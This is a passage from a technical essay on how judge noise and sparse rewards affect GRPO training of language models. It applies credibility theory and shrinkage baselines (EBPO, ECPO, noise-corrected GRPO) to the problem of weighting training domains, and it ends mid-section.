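*RAR²* rates single criteria, but a domain weight needs one figure for the reward that GRPO receives, which is the total score. Averaging the reliabilities of the criteria would not give it, because some of the noise cancels when the scores add up. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the noise variance of the total is that of one criterion divided by

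(Σw)² / Σw²

where the w's are the criteria's weights. Five equal criteria give 5. Five criteria with weights of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give only 1.9, because one of them dominates the score.

Adding up criteria averages out real differences between answers as well as noise, so the total may not be more reliable than a single criterion. For example, if ten equal criteria each have a reliability of 0.30 and independent errors, the total's reliability is also 0.30 when their true scores are uncorrelated, but rises to 0.61 when the true scores correlate at 0.3. Errors that affect several criteria at once, such as a judge being generous to an answer throughout, reduce this benefit.

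It is simpler to measure the total score directly. No published system has done this to set domain weights, but the formulas carry over with answers as the groups. The developer takes a sample of prompts from the domain, has the judge score every answer K times, and calculates

W = the variance of an answer's repeated total scores, averaged over all answers

B = the variance of the answers' average scores within a prompt, averaged over all prompts, minus W/K

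Z = B / (B + W/n)

Here n is the number of times the judge scores each answer in training, which can be smaller than K. Suppose five scorings of medical answers give W = 0.010 and a variance of 0.006 between the answers' averages. Then B is 0.004 and k is 2.5. Z is 0.29 if training uses one score per answer and 0.67 if it uses five.

Having only five or ten domains is no obstacle to this estimate, because it compares answers, not domains.

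If a mathematics checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer, W is zero, and Z is 1 whenever the answers differ at all. Z can be 1 even if 99% of the groups contain no success and so provide no learning signal. Any report of reliability therefore needs to include the share of groups that provide no signal.

Pooling the variances also suits Dr. GRPO better than GRPO, because GRPO rescales every group to the same spread, which gives groups with no real differences as much influence as the others. Suppose the between-variance is 0.02 in half of a domain's groups and zero in the rest, and the noise variance is 0.005 in all of them. The pooled reliability is 0.67 (0.010 out of 0.015), but the average reliability of the groups is only 0.40 (the mean of 0.80 and 0). A developer using GRPO could estimate this lower figure by scoring each group twice, computing the advantages separately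 from each round, and averaging the correlation between the two sets across groups.

Published figures for judge noise often understate the noise in a domain's reward, because they describe the average over a whole benchmark. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a panel of three judges graded the same responses three times. For each of three AI systems, average accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 percentage points between gradings. That average covers 5,414 separate claims, so errors on individual claims mostly cancel. They don't cancel this way in GRPO, which compares individual answers with each other.

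*RAR²* has more relevant figures, from three judges that each graded 100 fixed PRBench answers four times. The average score was about 29. As an illustration, the last two columns of this table add the approximate reliability a single score would have if the true scores of answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 5 or 2.5 points.

| Judge | Standard deviation of repeated scores | Answers with the same score all four times | Reliability if true scores spread by 5 | Reliability if they spread by 2.5 |
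| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.45 | 76% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.06 | 62% | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 5.42 | 40% | 0.46 | 0.18 |

A developer who switches to a cheaper judge therefore has to measure the domain again. Even with one judge, reliability may vary widely within a domain, which a single figure would not show. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed a safety benchmark in which the noise variance between repeated runs was 0.001 for specialized advice and 0.033 for sex crimes.

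### What rescoring with one judge misses

Repeated scoring holds the judge and its instructions fixed. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of language model ratings, points out that the result applies only to that judge with that prompt. Scores usually vary more between judges than between runs of the same judge. On *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation of scores for the same answer was 0.10 to 0.22 between judges and 0.04 to 0.05 between runs of one judge.

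Some of that disagreement is harmless in training. If a judge scores every answer 0.1 too high, GRPO removes the extra 0.1 when it subtracts the group mean. Disagreement about particular answers is harmful because subtracting the mean doesn't remove it. In the safety benchmark, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score to overall differences in strictness between the judges, and another 16.7% to disagreements over particular items. Noise between repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%, although it was large for individual items.

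When one judge scores all of a domain's answers, its own biases repeat every time, so they count as real differences and raise Z. Rescoring by that judge measures how much of an advantage is random, but not whether another competent judge would prefer the same answers. Adding judges gives a stricter test, although *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) warns that several judges may agree for the same wrong reason.

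### Why reliability changes during training

Reliability depends on how much the answers differ as well as on the judge. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt tend to become more alike, which lowers the between-variance and therefore Z, even if the judge is as consistent as before. In the table of judges, halving the spread of true scores lowers Claude Opus 5's reliability from 0.73 to 0.40.

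Psychologists call this range restriction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates it in a simulation that holds the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varies how much the answers differ. A standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 for the most similar answers to 0.68 for the most varied. Z is affected for the same reason, but the numbers don't transfer directly because this coefficient measures agreement among the items of a checklist, not agreement among repeated scores.

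Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, saw the spread of scores narrow in an actual training run. They kept the judge frozen while a model learned both to answer prompts and to write the rubrics. Between steps 50 and 700, the average standard deviation of scores within a group fell from 0.073 to 0.064. They didn't measure judge noise, but if its variance had stayed at 0.002, an invented figure, reliability would have fallen from about 0.62 to 0.51. The observed spread includes this noise, so the real differences would have shrunk faster than the observed spread did.

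In about three quarters of the groups in that run, every answer scored at least 0.8. High scores leave little room for differences because, as *SCOPE* (2026) notes, the variance of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is their average. The limit is 0.25 when m is 0.5, but 0.0475 when m is 0.95. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the same limit applies to the judge's noise, so the noise may shrink too. Reliability falls only if the real differences between answers shrink faster than the noise.

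For this reason, a developer should track W and B separately. If B falls while W stays the same, the answers have become more alike, perhaps because the model has learned all it can from the rubric. If W rises, the judge has become less consistent on the new answers. Rescoring a fixed set of old answers helps identify the cause, because any change in those scores must come from the judge or its instructions.

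*RAR²* avoids outdated estimates by recalculating them from each group's current answers. For a whole domain, a running estimate would take less compute. Two scores per answer are enough to separate W from B, so the developer could rescore a random tenth of the groups once, adding only 10% to the judge calls. The developer could also give older results less weight, as actuaries do when risks change over time. With thousands of answers per domain, the loss of precision would be small.

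It is unclear how often the estimate needs updating. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. Updating the network at every training step, instead of freezing it, raised the correlation between predicted and actual pass rates at the next step by only 0.017. Pass rates are easier to predict than reliability, which depends on small differences between answers, so Z may go out of date faster.

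## What noisy and sparse rewards do to learning, and how shrinkage helps

Rescoring the same answers shows how random a judge's verdicts are, but not how much that randomness harms the model. For tasks where every answer is either right or wrong, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trace most of the harm to one number:

J = (share of right answers the checker accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts)

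A perfect checker has a J of 1. J is 0 if the checker's verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative if it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. A checker can give mostly correct verdicts and still have a J of 0. For example, when only 5% of answers are right, a checker that rejects everything gives the correct verdict 95% of the time.

### Random errors in a checker

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.5. Suppose also that the model gets half its answers to a prompt right and that the group is large. The checker then accepts 65% of the answers, and its verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.477. GRPO therefore gives each accepted answer an advantage of 0.35/0.477, or about 0.73, and each rejected one −0.65/0.477, or about −1.36.

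One right answer in ten gets a negative advantage, and four wrong answers in ten get a positive one. On average, though, the signs come out correctly:

- right answers: 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.1 × 1.36 = 0.52
- wrong answers: 0.4 × 0.73 − 0.6 × 1.36 = −0.52

A perfect checker would give 1 and −1. The noisy one still moves the model in the right direction, at about half the speed.

Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation for how the probability of a wrong answer, p, changes during training. In its simplest form it is

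dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's verdicts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the checker is. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong answers multiply until they crowd out the right ones. The paper's summary for a positive J is that noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

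It also gives a rule of thumb that training takes about 1/J times as long, or twice as long for the example checker. The rule is only approximate because noise changes σ as well as J. According to the equation, going from 50% wrong answers to 10% takes 2.0 times as long with this checker as with a perfect one, but going from 50% to 1% takes 3.6 times as long. The slowdown is also larger on hard prompts. If the model gets only 5% of its answers right, it initially learns 4.5 times more slowly. Under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by σ, the average update is exactly J times the clean one at every level of difficulty.

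GRPO learns more slowly when verdicts are less reliable. If all right answers have the same chance of passing, and so do all wrong ones, the reliability of a single verdict is J²p(1 − p)/σ². Noise multiplies GRPO's average update by the square root of this reliability. In the first example, the reliability is 0.27, so the average update shrinks to 0.52 of its noise-free size. The advantages don't get smaller, so random movement replaces the lost signal.

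### What the model assumes

The equation applies only when the checker's errors are random, with probabilities that depend only on whether an answer is right, so it doesn't cover consistent errors that a policy can learn to exploit. It also describes training with small steps and large groups, so it leaves out chance variation in which answers the policy samples. And it treats each prompt separately, so it can't describe how one domain affects another.

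The model needs some right answers to learn from, because a prompt with p = 1, where every answer is wrong, stays there. The analysis also predicts that answers lose variety, as the right approach that was most likely at the start gradually displaces the other right ones.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They flipped the verdicts of the programs' tests at fixed rates, used groups of eight answers and no drift penalty, and repeated each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After two passes through the data, the results were:

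| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly large for a checker only slightly worse than a coin toss, but it comes from a single setting, and the length limit may also have contributed. The training code gives zero to answers that exceed the limit, so if the answers grew longer as the model got worse, J would have fallen further.

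It is still unknown whether training with noisy rewards would eventually perform as well as training with clean ones. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues make no claim about whether they would have caught up.

The type of error also matters. Of the two checkers with a J of 0.3, the one that rejected right answers did less harm than the one that accepted wrong ones. Rad and colleagues connect this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas for that stage predict the opposite result. The early stage explains the result better. At the model's starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 for the checker that accepts nothing wrong and 0.68 for the one that accepts nearly everything, so the model should initially learn 2.3 times as fast with the first.

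### When noise changes the end point

A drift penalty changes the conclusion, because it pulls the model back toward its earlier behaviour, and noise weakens the effect of the reward but not of the penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a fixed penalty, a model trained on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than it would with clean rewards, though still above its starting point. Rad and colleagues also find that a penalty makes the model settle between its starting accuracy and perfect accuracy.

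The size of this effect depends on the penalty. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, if the penalty's coefficient is 1, a model that starts at 20% accuracy on a prompt ends at 68% with a perfect checker and at 41% with the example checker. If the coefficient is 0.1, the model ends above 99.9% with either checker. Noise can therefore change a model's final accuracy as well as how fast it learns, but the change in final accuracy may be too small to notice when the penalty is weak.

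### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a checker errs, they can adjust its verdicts. El Mansouri and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Set aside 20% of the data and spoil half of its correct answers, by changing numbers in mathematics or adding bugs to programs.
2. Count how often the reward model accepts a wrong answer (a) and how often it rejects a right one (b).
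3. During training, replace each verdict r, which is 0 or 1, with (r − a)/(1 − a − b).
4. Subtract the group mean. Under GRPO, also divide by an estimate of how much the answers' true correctness varies.

The denominator in step 3 is J. For the checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, an acceptance earns a corrected reward of 1.2 and a rejection earns −0.8. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 1 and a wrong one averages 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, which are the same averages a perfect checker would give.

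Step 4 needs its own estimate because GRPO's usual division would cancel the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues take the variance of the corrected rewards and subtract the part due to the checker's errors. The result can be negative, as in Bühlmann's method, in which case they replace it with a small positive number.

They first tested the correction with artificial errors, training Qwen3-0.6B with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With clean rewards, the model reached 74.3%.

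| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 5% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 70% | 20% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 60% | 30% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction recovered more than half of the loss at a J of 0.5, but less than a third at 0.1.

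They then used existing reward models and estimated their error rates. In mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B had the largest gain, 6.7 points (from 52.5% to 59.2%), with a reward model that rejected 39% of right answers. The other three combinations gained between 2.3 and 4.5 points. In programming, the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers. The correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.55% to 8.68%.

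The smaller gains may be within the variation between runs. One GRPO test applied step 3 but kept the usual division, which should give the same advantages as no correction. But its accuracy was 3.7 points lower than the uncorrected run with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. The full correction beat the uncorrected runs by 2.7 and 2.8 points.

There is also some doubt about why the correction works under Dr. GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes *a* from the formula, so the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/*J*. Adam would cancel this constant, except for its effect on the balance between the reward and the drift penalty. That fits the theory, in which noise lowers final accuracy because of the penalty. A developer might therefore get the same benefit by reducing the penalty.

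Small values of J are hard to estimate. By El Mansouri and colleagues' bound, 877 right answers and 877 wrong ones are enough to estimate J to within 20%, with 95% confidence, when J is 0.5. When J is 0.1, the bound rises to about 21,900 of each. The answers must also be known to be right or wrong, and deliberately spoiled answers may be easier to catch than a model's own mistakes.

### When successes are rare

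When rewards are sparse, some groups give no update because all their answers get the same reward. Many of the remaining groups contain exactly one success, and their update depends heavily on that answer. GRPO gives every token in the answer the same advantage, so it also reinforces any irrelevant steps or odd phrasing.

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, give a formula for how noisy such an update is. For k successes among G answers, the squared ratio of signal to noise is

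|μ₁ − μ₀|² / (V₁/k + V₀/(G − k))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average directions in parameter space that make right and wrong answers more likely, and V₁ and V₀ are the variances of individual answers' directions around them. With one success, nothing averages out the first kind of variance. The table applies the formula to groups of 16, assuming that V₁ and V₀ are equal:

| Successes | Advantage of each success | Groups needed to match the precision of one evenly split group |
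| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.87 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.65 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1 |

If most of a domain's informative groups contain only one success, the domain therefore needs about four times as many informative groups for an equally precise update.

A checker's errors do more harm when success is rare. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. Even with a high J of 0.89, the checker accepts 90 right answers and 99 wrong ones out of 10,000, so more than half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Learning still goes in the right direction on average, because right answers are much more likely to pass than wrong ones. But in any one group, the answer with the large positive advantage is probably wrong.

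Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, compared rewards that only a few actions earn with rewards that arrive only at the end of a task. They used a simple mathematical model in which an agent learns to reach a target. When only a few actions earn a reward, learning time grows exponentially with the agent's initial distance from the target. Learning takes roughly fifteen times as long if the agent starts four target widths away instead of three, counting the spread of its exploration as part of the width. Delaying the reward until the end does comparatively little harm, because the agent learns to reach the target just as quickly and then needs only a short further phase to improve its route.

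Their agent has far simpler choices than a language model, so the numbers don't apply to language models, but the result supports treating the rarity of success as the main problem. Vastola and Rajan also found that learning time can grow polynomially rather than exponentially when the situations vary a lot, because the agent temporarily explores more widely.

### Shrinking the baseline

GRPO estimates how hard a prompt is from a handful of answers, the same position an insurer is in with a small group's claims. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EBPO*, apply empirical Bayes shrinkage to this estimate. Their baseline is

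baseline = (1 − S) × (the group's average) + S × (the average over all prompts)

S = (σ²/G) / (σ²/G + τ²)

where σ² is the variance of rewards within a prompt, τ² is the variance between prompts and G is the number of answers. S is the complement of the credibility factor, 1 − Z.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of all answers succeed, σ² is 0.16 and each group has four answers, so the sampling noise σ²/G is 0.04. The observed group averages have a variance of 0.12. Bühlmann's method would subtract the sampling noise from this variance to get a τ² of 0.08, which makes S 0.33. Han and colleagues skip the subtraction because it can give a negative variance, so their S is 0.25. This raises the baseline's expected squared error only slightly, from 0.0267 with the best S to 0.0275. Using the group's average alone gives an error of 0.040.

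If all four answers fail, the baseline is now 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 instead of 0, so each answer gets an advantage of −0.10. The group would have contributed nothing before, but now it makes the model slightly less likely to repeat its failures. It still gives no information about what a right answer looks like, so it doesn't replace a success. The effect is stronger when the model usually succeeds on other prompts and almost vanishes when it usually fails on them.

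Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, with the prompts ordered by topic. The table gives the average accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Answers per prompt | GRPO | EBPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 58.7 | 64.4 | +5.7 |
| 8 | 54.3 | 65.5 | +11.3 |
| 16 | 63.2 | 64.6 | +1.5 |
| 32 | 62.9 | 62.4 | −0.5 |

Shrinkage should help less as groups grow, and in the example S would fall to about 0.06 with 32 answers. The results follow this pattern except at eight answers, where GRPO did worse than with four. EBPO's 11.3-point gain there is probably partly due to an unlucky GRPO run. With four answers per prompt, EBPO also beat GRPO by 1.0 point on Llama 3.1-8B and 1.5 on Qwen3-14B, although its average on Qwen3-14B was practically the same as DAPO's.

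When a model trains on several domains, baselines can be shrunk toward a joint average or toward each domain's own average. Han and colleagues warn that an average over very different tasks can be a poor estimate for any of them, and they prove that a topic's own average gives a smaller error. Suppose mathematics answers average 0.3 and medical answers 0.6, in equal numbers. With an S of 0.25, shrinking toward the joint average of 0.45 makes the mathematics baselines about 0.04 higher than shrinking toward their own average would, and the medical baselines about 0.04 lower. Keeping a separate running average for each domain avoids this.

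EBPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group, so the scale of a domain's rewards affects that domain's influence, as it does under Dr. GRPO.

### Keeping the update unbiased

EBPO's baseline shares a small flaw with GRPO's. Each answer's own reward is part of the average it is compared with, which biases the update. A baseline that doesn't depend on the answer causes no bias. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some more likely makes others less likely, and the directions that raise each answer's probability average out to zero over the answers the policy writes. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore doesn't change the average update, although a well-chosen number makes the update less noisy.

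Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, therefore leave the answer out of its own baseline:

baseline = (1 − λ) × (average of the other answers to the prompt) + λ × (average over the other prompts)

λ = [(n − 1)/n] × v/(v + s)

Here n is the number of prompts in the batch, v is the sampling variance of the average of a prompt's other answers, and s is the variance of the prompts' true averages. This is again 1 − Z, with a small adjustment for the number of prompts. In practice, the method estimates s from the observed averages without subtracting their noise, as EBPO does, so λ is also about 0.25 in the example with a 40% success rate. The advantages, before EBPO's normalization over the batch, are:

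| Successes in a group of four | Group average as baseline | EBPO | *Shrinking the Variance* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 for each failure | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.75 for the success, −0.25 for each failure | 0.71 and −0.29 | 0.90 and −0.35 |
| 4 | 0 for each success | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In four training runs, this baseline reduced gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1%, compared with a baseline that averages only the prompt's other answers. Accuracy rose by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms on mathematics benchmarks and by 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles.

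The most careful comparison used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K, with five runs for each setting. The shrinkage baseline beat the best of five alternatives by 0.4 points with two answers per prompt, 0.9 with four and 0.6 with eight. These gains are modest, but the method adds no settings to tune and almost no computation. As the formula predicts, λ was smaller with more answers per prompt. It also fell during training, as the policy's answers to each prompt became more alike.

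Shrinkage can also help in domains without checkable answers. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues tested it with rewards from a learned model of human preferences, whose scores aren't limited to 0 and 1. With shrinkage, the trained model's win rate on a creative writing benchmark was 23.4%, compared with 20.2% without it, and its win rates on two general chat benchmarks rose by 1.4 and 1.8 points.

### Credit for rarely seen actions

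The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an agent completes a task in many steps. Several attempts at the task may reach the same situation and then take different actions. GiGPO gives credit to single actions by comparing the results of these attempts from that point on, and it adds the normalized difference to GRPO's ordinary advantage.

*When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong with an example in which eight attempts reach the same state. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The other takes action B and also succeeds. GiGPO gives each success an advantage of 0.38 and the failure −2.65, so A averages −0.05 and B gets 0.38. The policy therefore moves toward B because of a single lucky attempt. The share of such states, where one action is tried repeatedly and others perhaps only once, rose from 9% to 28% during training.

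Their method, ECPO, first shrinks each action's success rate toward the average of the state:

shrunken rate = (n × the action's average + κ × the state's average) / (n + κ)

An action's own record gets a weight of n/(n + κ) after n attempts. This is Bühlmann's formula with a fixed constant, κ, which ECPO sets to 2. The state's average is 0.875, so A moves from 0.857 to 0.861 and B from 1 to 0.917. B is still ahead, but by much less. ECPO then divides the differences from the state's average by their standard deviation, which magnifies them again, to −0.45 for A and 1.34 for B.

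What removes most of B's credit in this example is the next step, a gate that multiplies both numbers by

tanh(n/2) × B_s / (B_s + W_s)

where n is now the number of attempts that reached the state, B_s is the variance of results between the actions and W_s is the variance within them. For eight attempts the first factor is almost 1. Here B_s is 0.0022 and W_s is 0.107, so the choice of action explains only 2% of the variation. The final credit is −0.01 for A and 0.03 for B, and GRPO's ordinary advantage determines nearly the whole update. (The published settings include a minimum gate value of 0.5 for certain states, where the gate would suppress less.)

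The tests used ALFWorld, in which an agent does household tasks in a text-based world, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Benchmark | GiGPO | ECPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ALFWorld | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | WebShop | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 90.8 | 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 72.4 | 74.7 |

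The gains on the larger model are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, so the evidence comes mostly from the smaller model. On that model, shrinkage alone raised the ALFWorld score to 89.8 and the gate alone raised it to 89.6, so both seem to contribute. The score on one type of task, which involves two objects, fell from 91.7 to 81.7.

ECPO's advantage persisted with more attempts per task, at least over the range tested, whereas EBPO's disappeared. ECPO gained 4.7 points with four attempts, 5.2 with eight and 3.9 with ten. This is probably because extra attempts mostly repeat the policy's most common action, which leaves rare actions as poorly tested as before. But ECPO depends on attempts returning to the same states. Two written answers to a medical question rarely pass through exactly the same text, so ECPO would have little to compare there.

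### Why better estimates leave the domain weights alone

A more accurate baseline makes a domain's update less noisy without changing its average. If mathematics supplies 60% of the expected update before *Shrinking the Variance* changes the baselines, it still supplies 60% afterward. Noisy domains may benefit more than others because their baselines start out less accurate, but the developer still has to choose their weights.

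ECPO's gate is closer to a credibility weight, because it multiplies part of the advantage by a ratio of variances. But the gate compares actions within one state and doesn't reduce the ordinary advantage that every attempt receives, so a domain with unreliable final rewards would keep its full influence through the ordinary advantage.

Noise correction would change the balance between domains if each had its own error rates, but in the opposite direction from a credibility factor. Suppose mathematics has a perfect checker and the medical judge has a J of 0.5. Under Dr. GRPO, noise halves the average medical update that a perfect judge would give. The correction doubles the medical advantages to restore it, which also doubles their random errors. A credibility factor would reduce the medical advantages further.

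Nobody has compared the two approaches on a mixture of domains. Every training run in these studies used a single source of rewards.

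## Turning reliability into a training weight

When an insurer gives a small group's record a credibility factor (Z) of 0.30, the other 70% of the estimate comes from the average over all groups, so the group still gets a full price. If a developer multiplies a domain's advantages by 0.30, nothing fills in the other 70%, and the model learns less from that domain. Credibility theory gives the best estimate of a quantity, such as next year's claims or an answer's true score. A training weight also reflects how much the domain matters, which no formula about measurement error can supply. A developer who wants to use Z as a weight therefore has to know what quantity Z is helping to estimate and what should replace the missing 70%.

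### The best multiplier for a noisy gradient

One candidate is the domain's gradient. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the true gradient, which is the average over every prompt and answer the domain could supply. Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, worked out how far to shrink such an estimate. In one dimension, let p be the true gradient and σ² the variance of the noise around it. Multiplying the observed gradient by γ gives

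expected squared error = (1 − γ)² × p² + γ² × σ²

The first term is the cost of shrinking a correct signal, and the second is the noise that remains. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best multiplier:

γ = p² / (p² + σ²)

This is Bühlmann's formula with the squared signal in place of the between-variance, and with zero in place of the overall average. Balles and Hennig illustrate it with two parameters:

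| True gradient | Standard deviation of the noise | Best multiplier | Average update after shrinking | Squared error before | Squared error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 2.25 | 0.69 |

Shrinking cuts the total error by more than half, but it also changes the direction of the average update. The second parameter should move half as far as the first, but after shrinking it moves only a fifth as far. The same thing happens with one multiplier per domain, where p² is the squared length of the domain's gradient and σ² is its total noise variance.

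In practice p is unknown, so Balles and Hennig estimate it from a running average of past gradients. They report that trying to correct the bias in the resulting multiplier destabilized training. In their tests on three image classifiers and a small language model, none of which involved reinforcement learning, the methods that shrank noisy gradients did at least as well as the same methods without shrinkage.

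They also show that Adam already does something similar for each parameter by taking shorter steps where the gradient is noisy relative to its size. But Adam receives only the sum of the domains' gradients, so if the ethics judge makes a parameter's gradient noisy, Adam shortens the whole step for that parameter, including the part that came from mathematics.

A large p² may also be a poor sign that a domain is worth training on. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) tested a sampler that draws tasks in proportion to their gradients. The more strongly the sampler favoured tasks with large gradients, the lower the average performance.

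### The best multiplier for a noisy score

Rescoring the same answers measures noise in the scores, not in the gradient, so the resulting Z is different from γ, but it can still be used to derive a multiplier. Suppose an ethics judge gives an answer 0.80 in a group that averages 0.60, and Z is 0.30. The best estimate of the answer's true score is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.66. Its estimated advantage before normalization is then 0.06, which is the observed advantage of 0.20 times Z. Under Dr. GRPO, a developer can multiply a domain's advantages by its Z if Z is about the same in all of the domain's groups.

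Standard GRPO needs a milder multiplier, because its division by the standard deviation already shrinks a noisy domain's average update to √Z of the noise-free size. Multiplying by √Z as well brings the average update down to Z. A developer who multiplies GRPO's advantages by the full Z discounts the domain more than the formula recommends. With a Z of 0.30, the average update would be 16% of its noise-free size instead of 30%. (This is a derivation for large groups, and nobody has tested it in training.)

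### What receives the remaining trust

In insurance, the complement is nearly always an average over other groups. In training there are several candidates:

| Complement | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| No update | Without evidence, the model's current behaviour in the domain is the best guess |
| The average gradient of all domains | The domains need similar changes to the model |
| A reward model shared by similar domains | The same qualities make an answer good in each of them |
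| The domain's own past gradients | The change the domain needs shifts slowly |

A plain multiplier does the first. Only the ratios between weights matter, so reducing one domain's influence increases that of the others, even though the multiplier seems to assume nothing about them. If ethics has a Z of 0.30 and mathematics 0.95, mathematics gains influence relative to ethics.

With the average gradient, each domain's gradient g_d becomes Z_d g_d + (1 − Z_d) ḡ, where ḡ is the simple average. Adding these up over all domains gives

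total update = Σ (1 + Z_d − Z̄) g_d

where Z̄ is the average of the Z's. Suppose that mathematics, medicine and ethics have Z's of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.30. Their shares of the update are then 44%, 33% and 23%, which is a gentle discount. If all the Z's were equal, the shrinkage would have no effect on the total at all.

*Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* recommends a complement in which each group counts in proportion to its Z. The shares are then 51%, 32% and 16%, the same as a developer gets by weighting each domain by its Z and rescaling the weights to sum to one. The two methods therefore lead to the same training run, although one assumes that the domains need similar changes and the other appears not to. The assumption of similarity is weak because training on one domain sometimes helps another and sometimes harms it.

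A shared reward model is the only complement in the table that adds new evidence about the answers. The developer would blend the ethics judge's score for each ethics answer with the shared model's score, and ethics would keep its full share of training. For CARE-RL, Zhang and colleagues built this kind of model, a single judge for tasks without checkable answers, but they don't blend its scores with others. The right blend depends on how large each source's errors are. If the ethics judge's noise variance is 0.007, the shared model's mean squared error is 0.003 and their errors are unrelated, the ethics judge should get a weight of 0.30. If the shared model's mean squared error were 0.014, that weight would rise to 0.67.

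Past gradients have been tried as a complement for the whole update, without separating domains. *Stein-Rule Shrinkage for Stochastic Gradient Estimation in High Dimensions* (2026) shrinks each new gradient toward the running average m of earlier ones:

m + [1 − (q − 2)σ² / ‖g − m‖²] × (g − m)

This is the James-Stein formula with negative multipliers set to zero, where q is the number of parameters and g is the new gradient. This version treats each parameter as a group, so it doesn't need many domains. A developer could apply the formula to each domain separately, but if the judge has made the same error throughout, the running average contains that error too.

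*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) presents SCALE, a method for training agents that act over many steps, which has a working fallback of this kind. SCALE adds two advantages, one from the predicted reward and one from the predicted chance of success, and multiplies the second by a reliability factor between 0 and 1. When the success predictor is poor, the update falls back on the first advantage. The factor is the product of two measures of how much better the predictor does than a constant guess. If 40% of attempts succeed, a constant guess has a mean squared error of 0.24. A predictor with an error of 0.12 and no overall bias scores 0.5 on both measures, so its factor is 0.25. This discounts the second advantage more steeply than an actuary would, because the two measures are equal whenever the predictor is unbiased, so multiplying them squares the reliability. SCALE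 raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over competing methods.

### Value weight times reliability

The simplest rule for whole domains multiplies a domain's value weight v by its reliability and rescales the results to sum to one:

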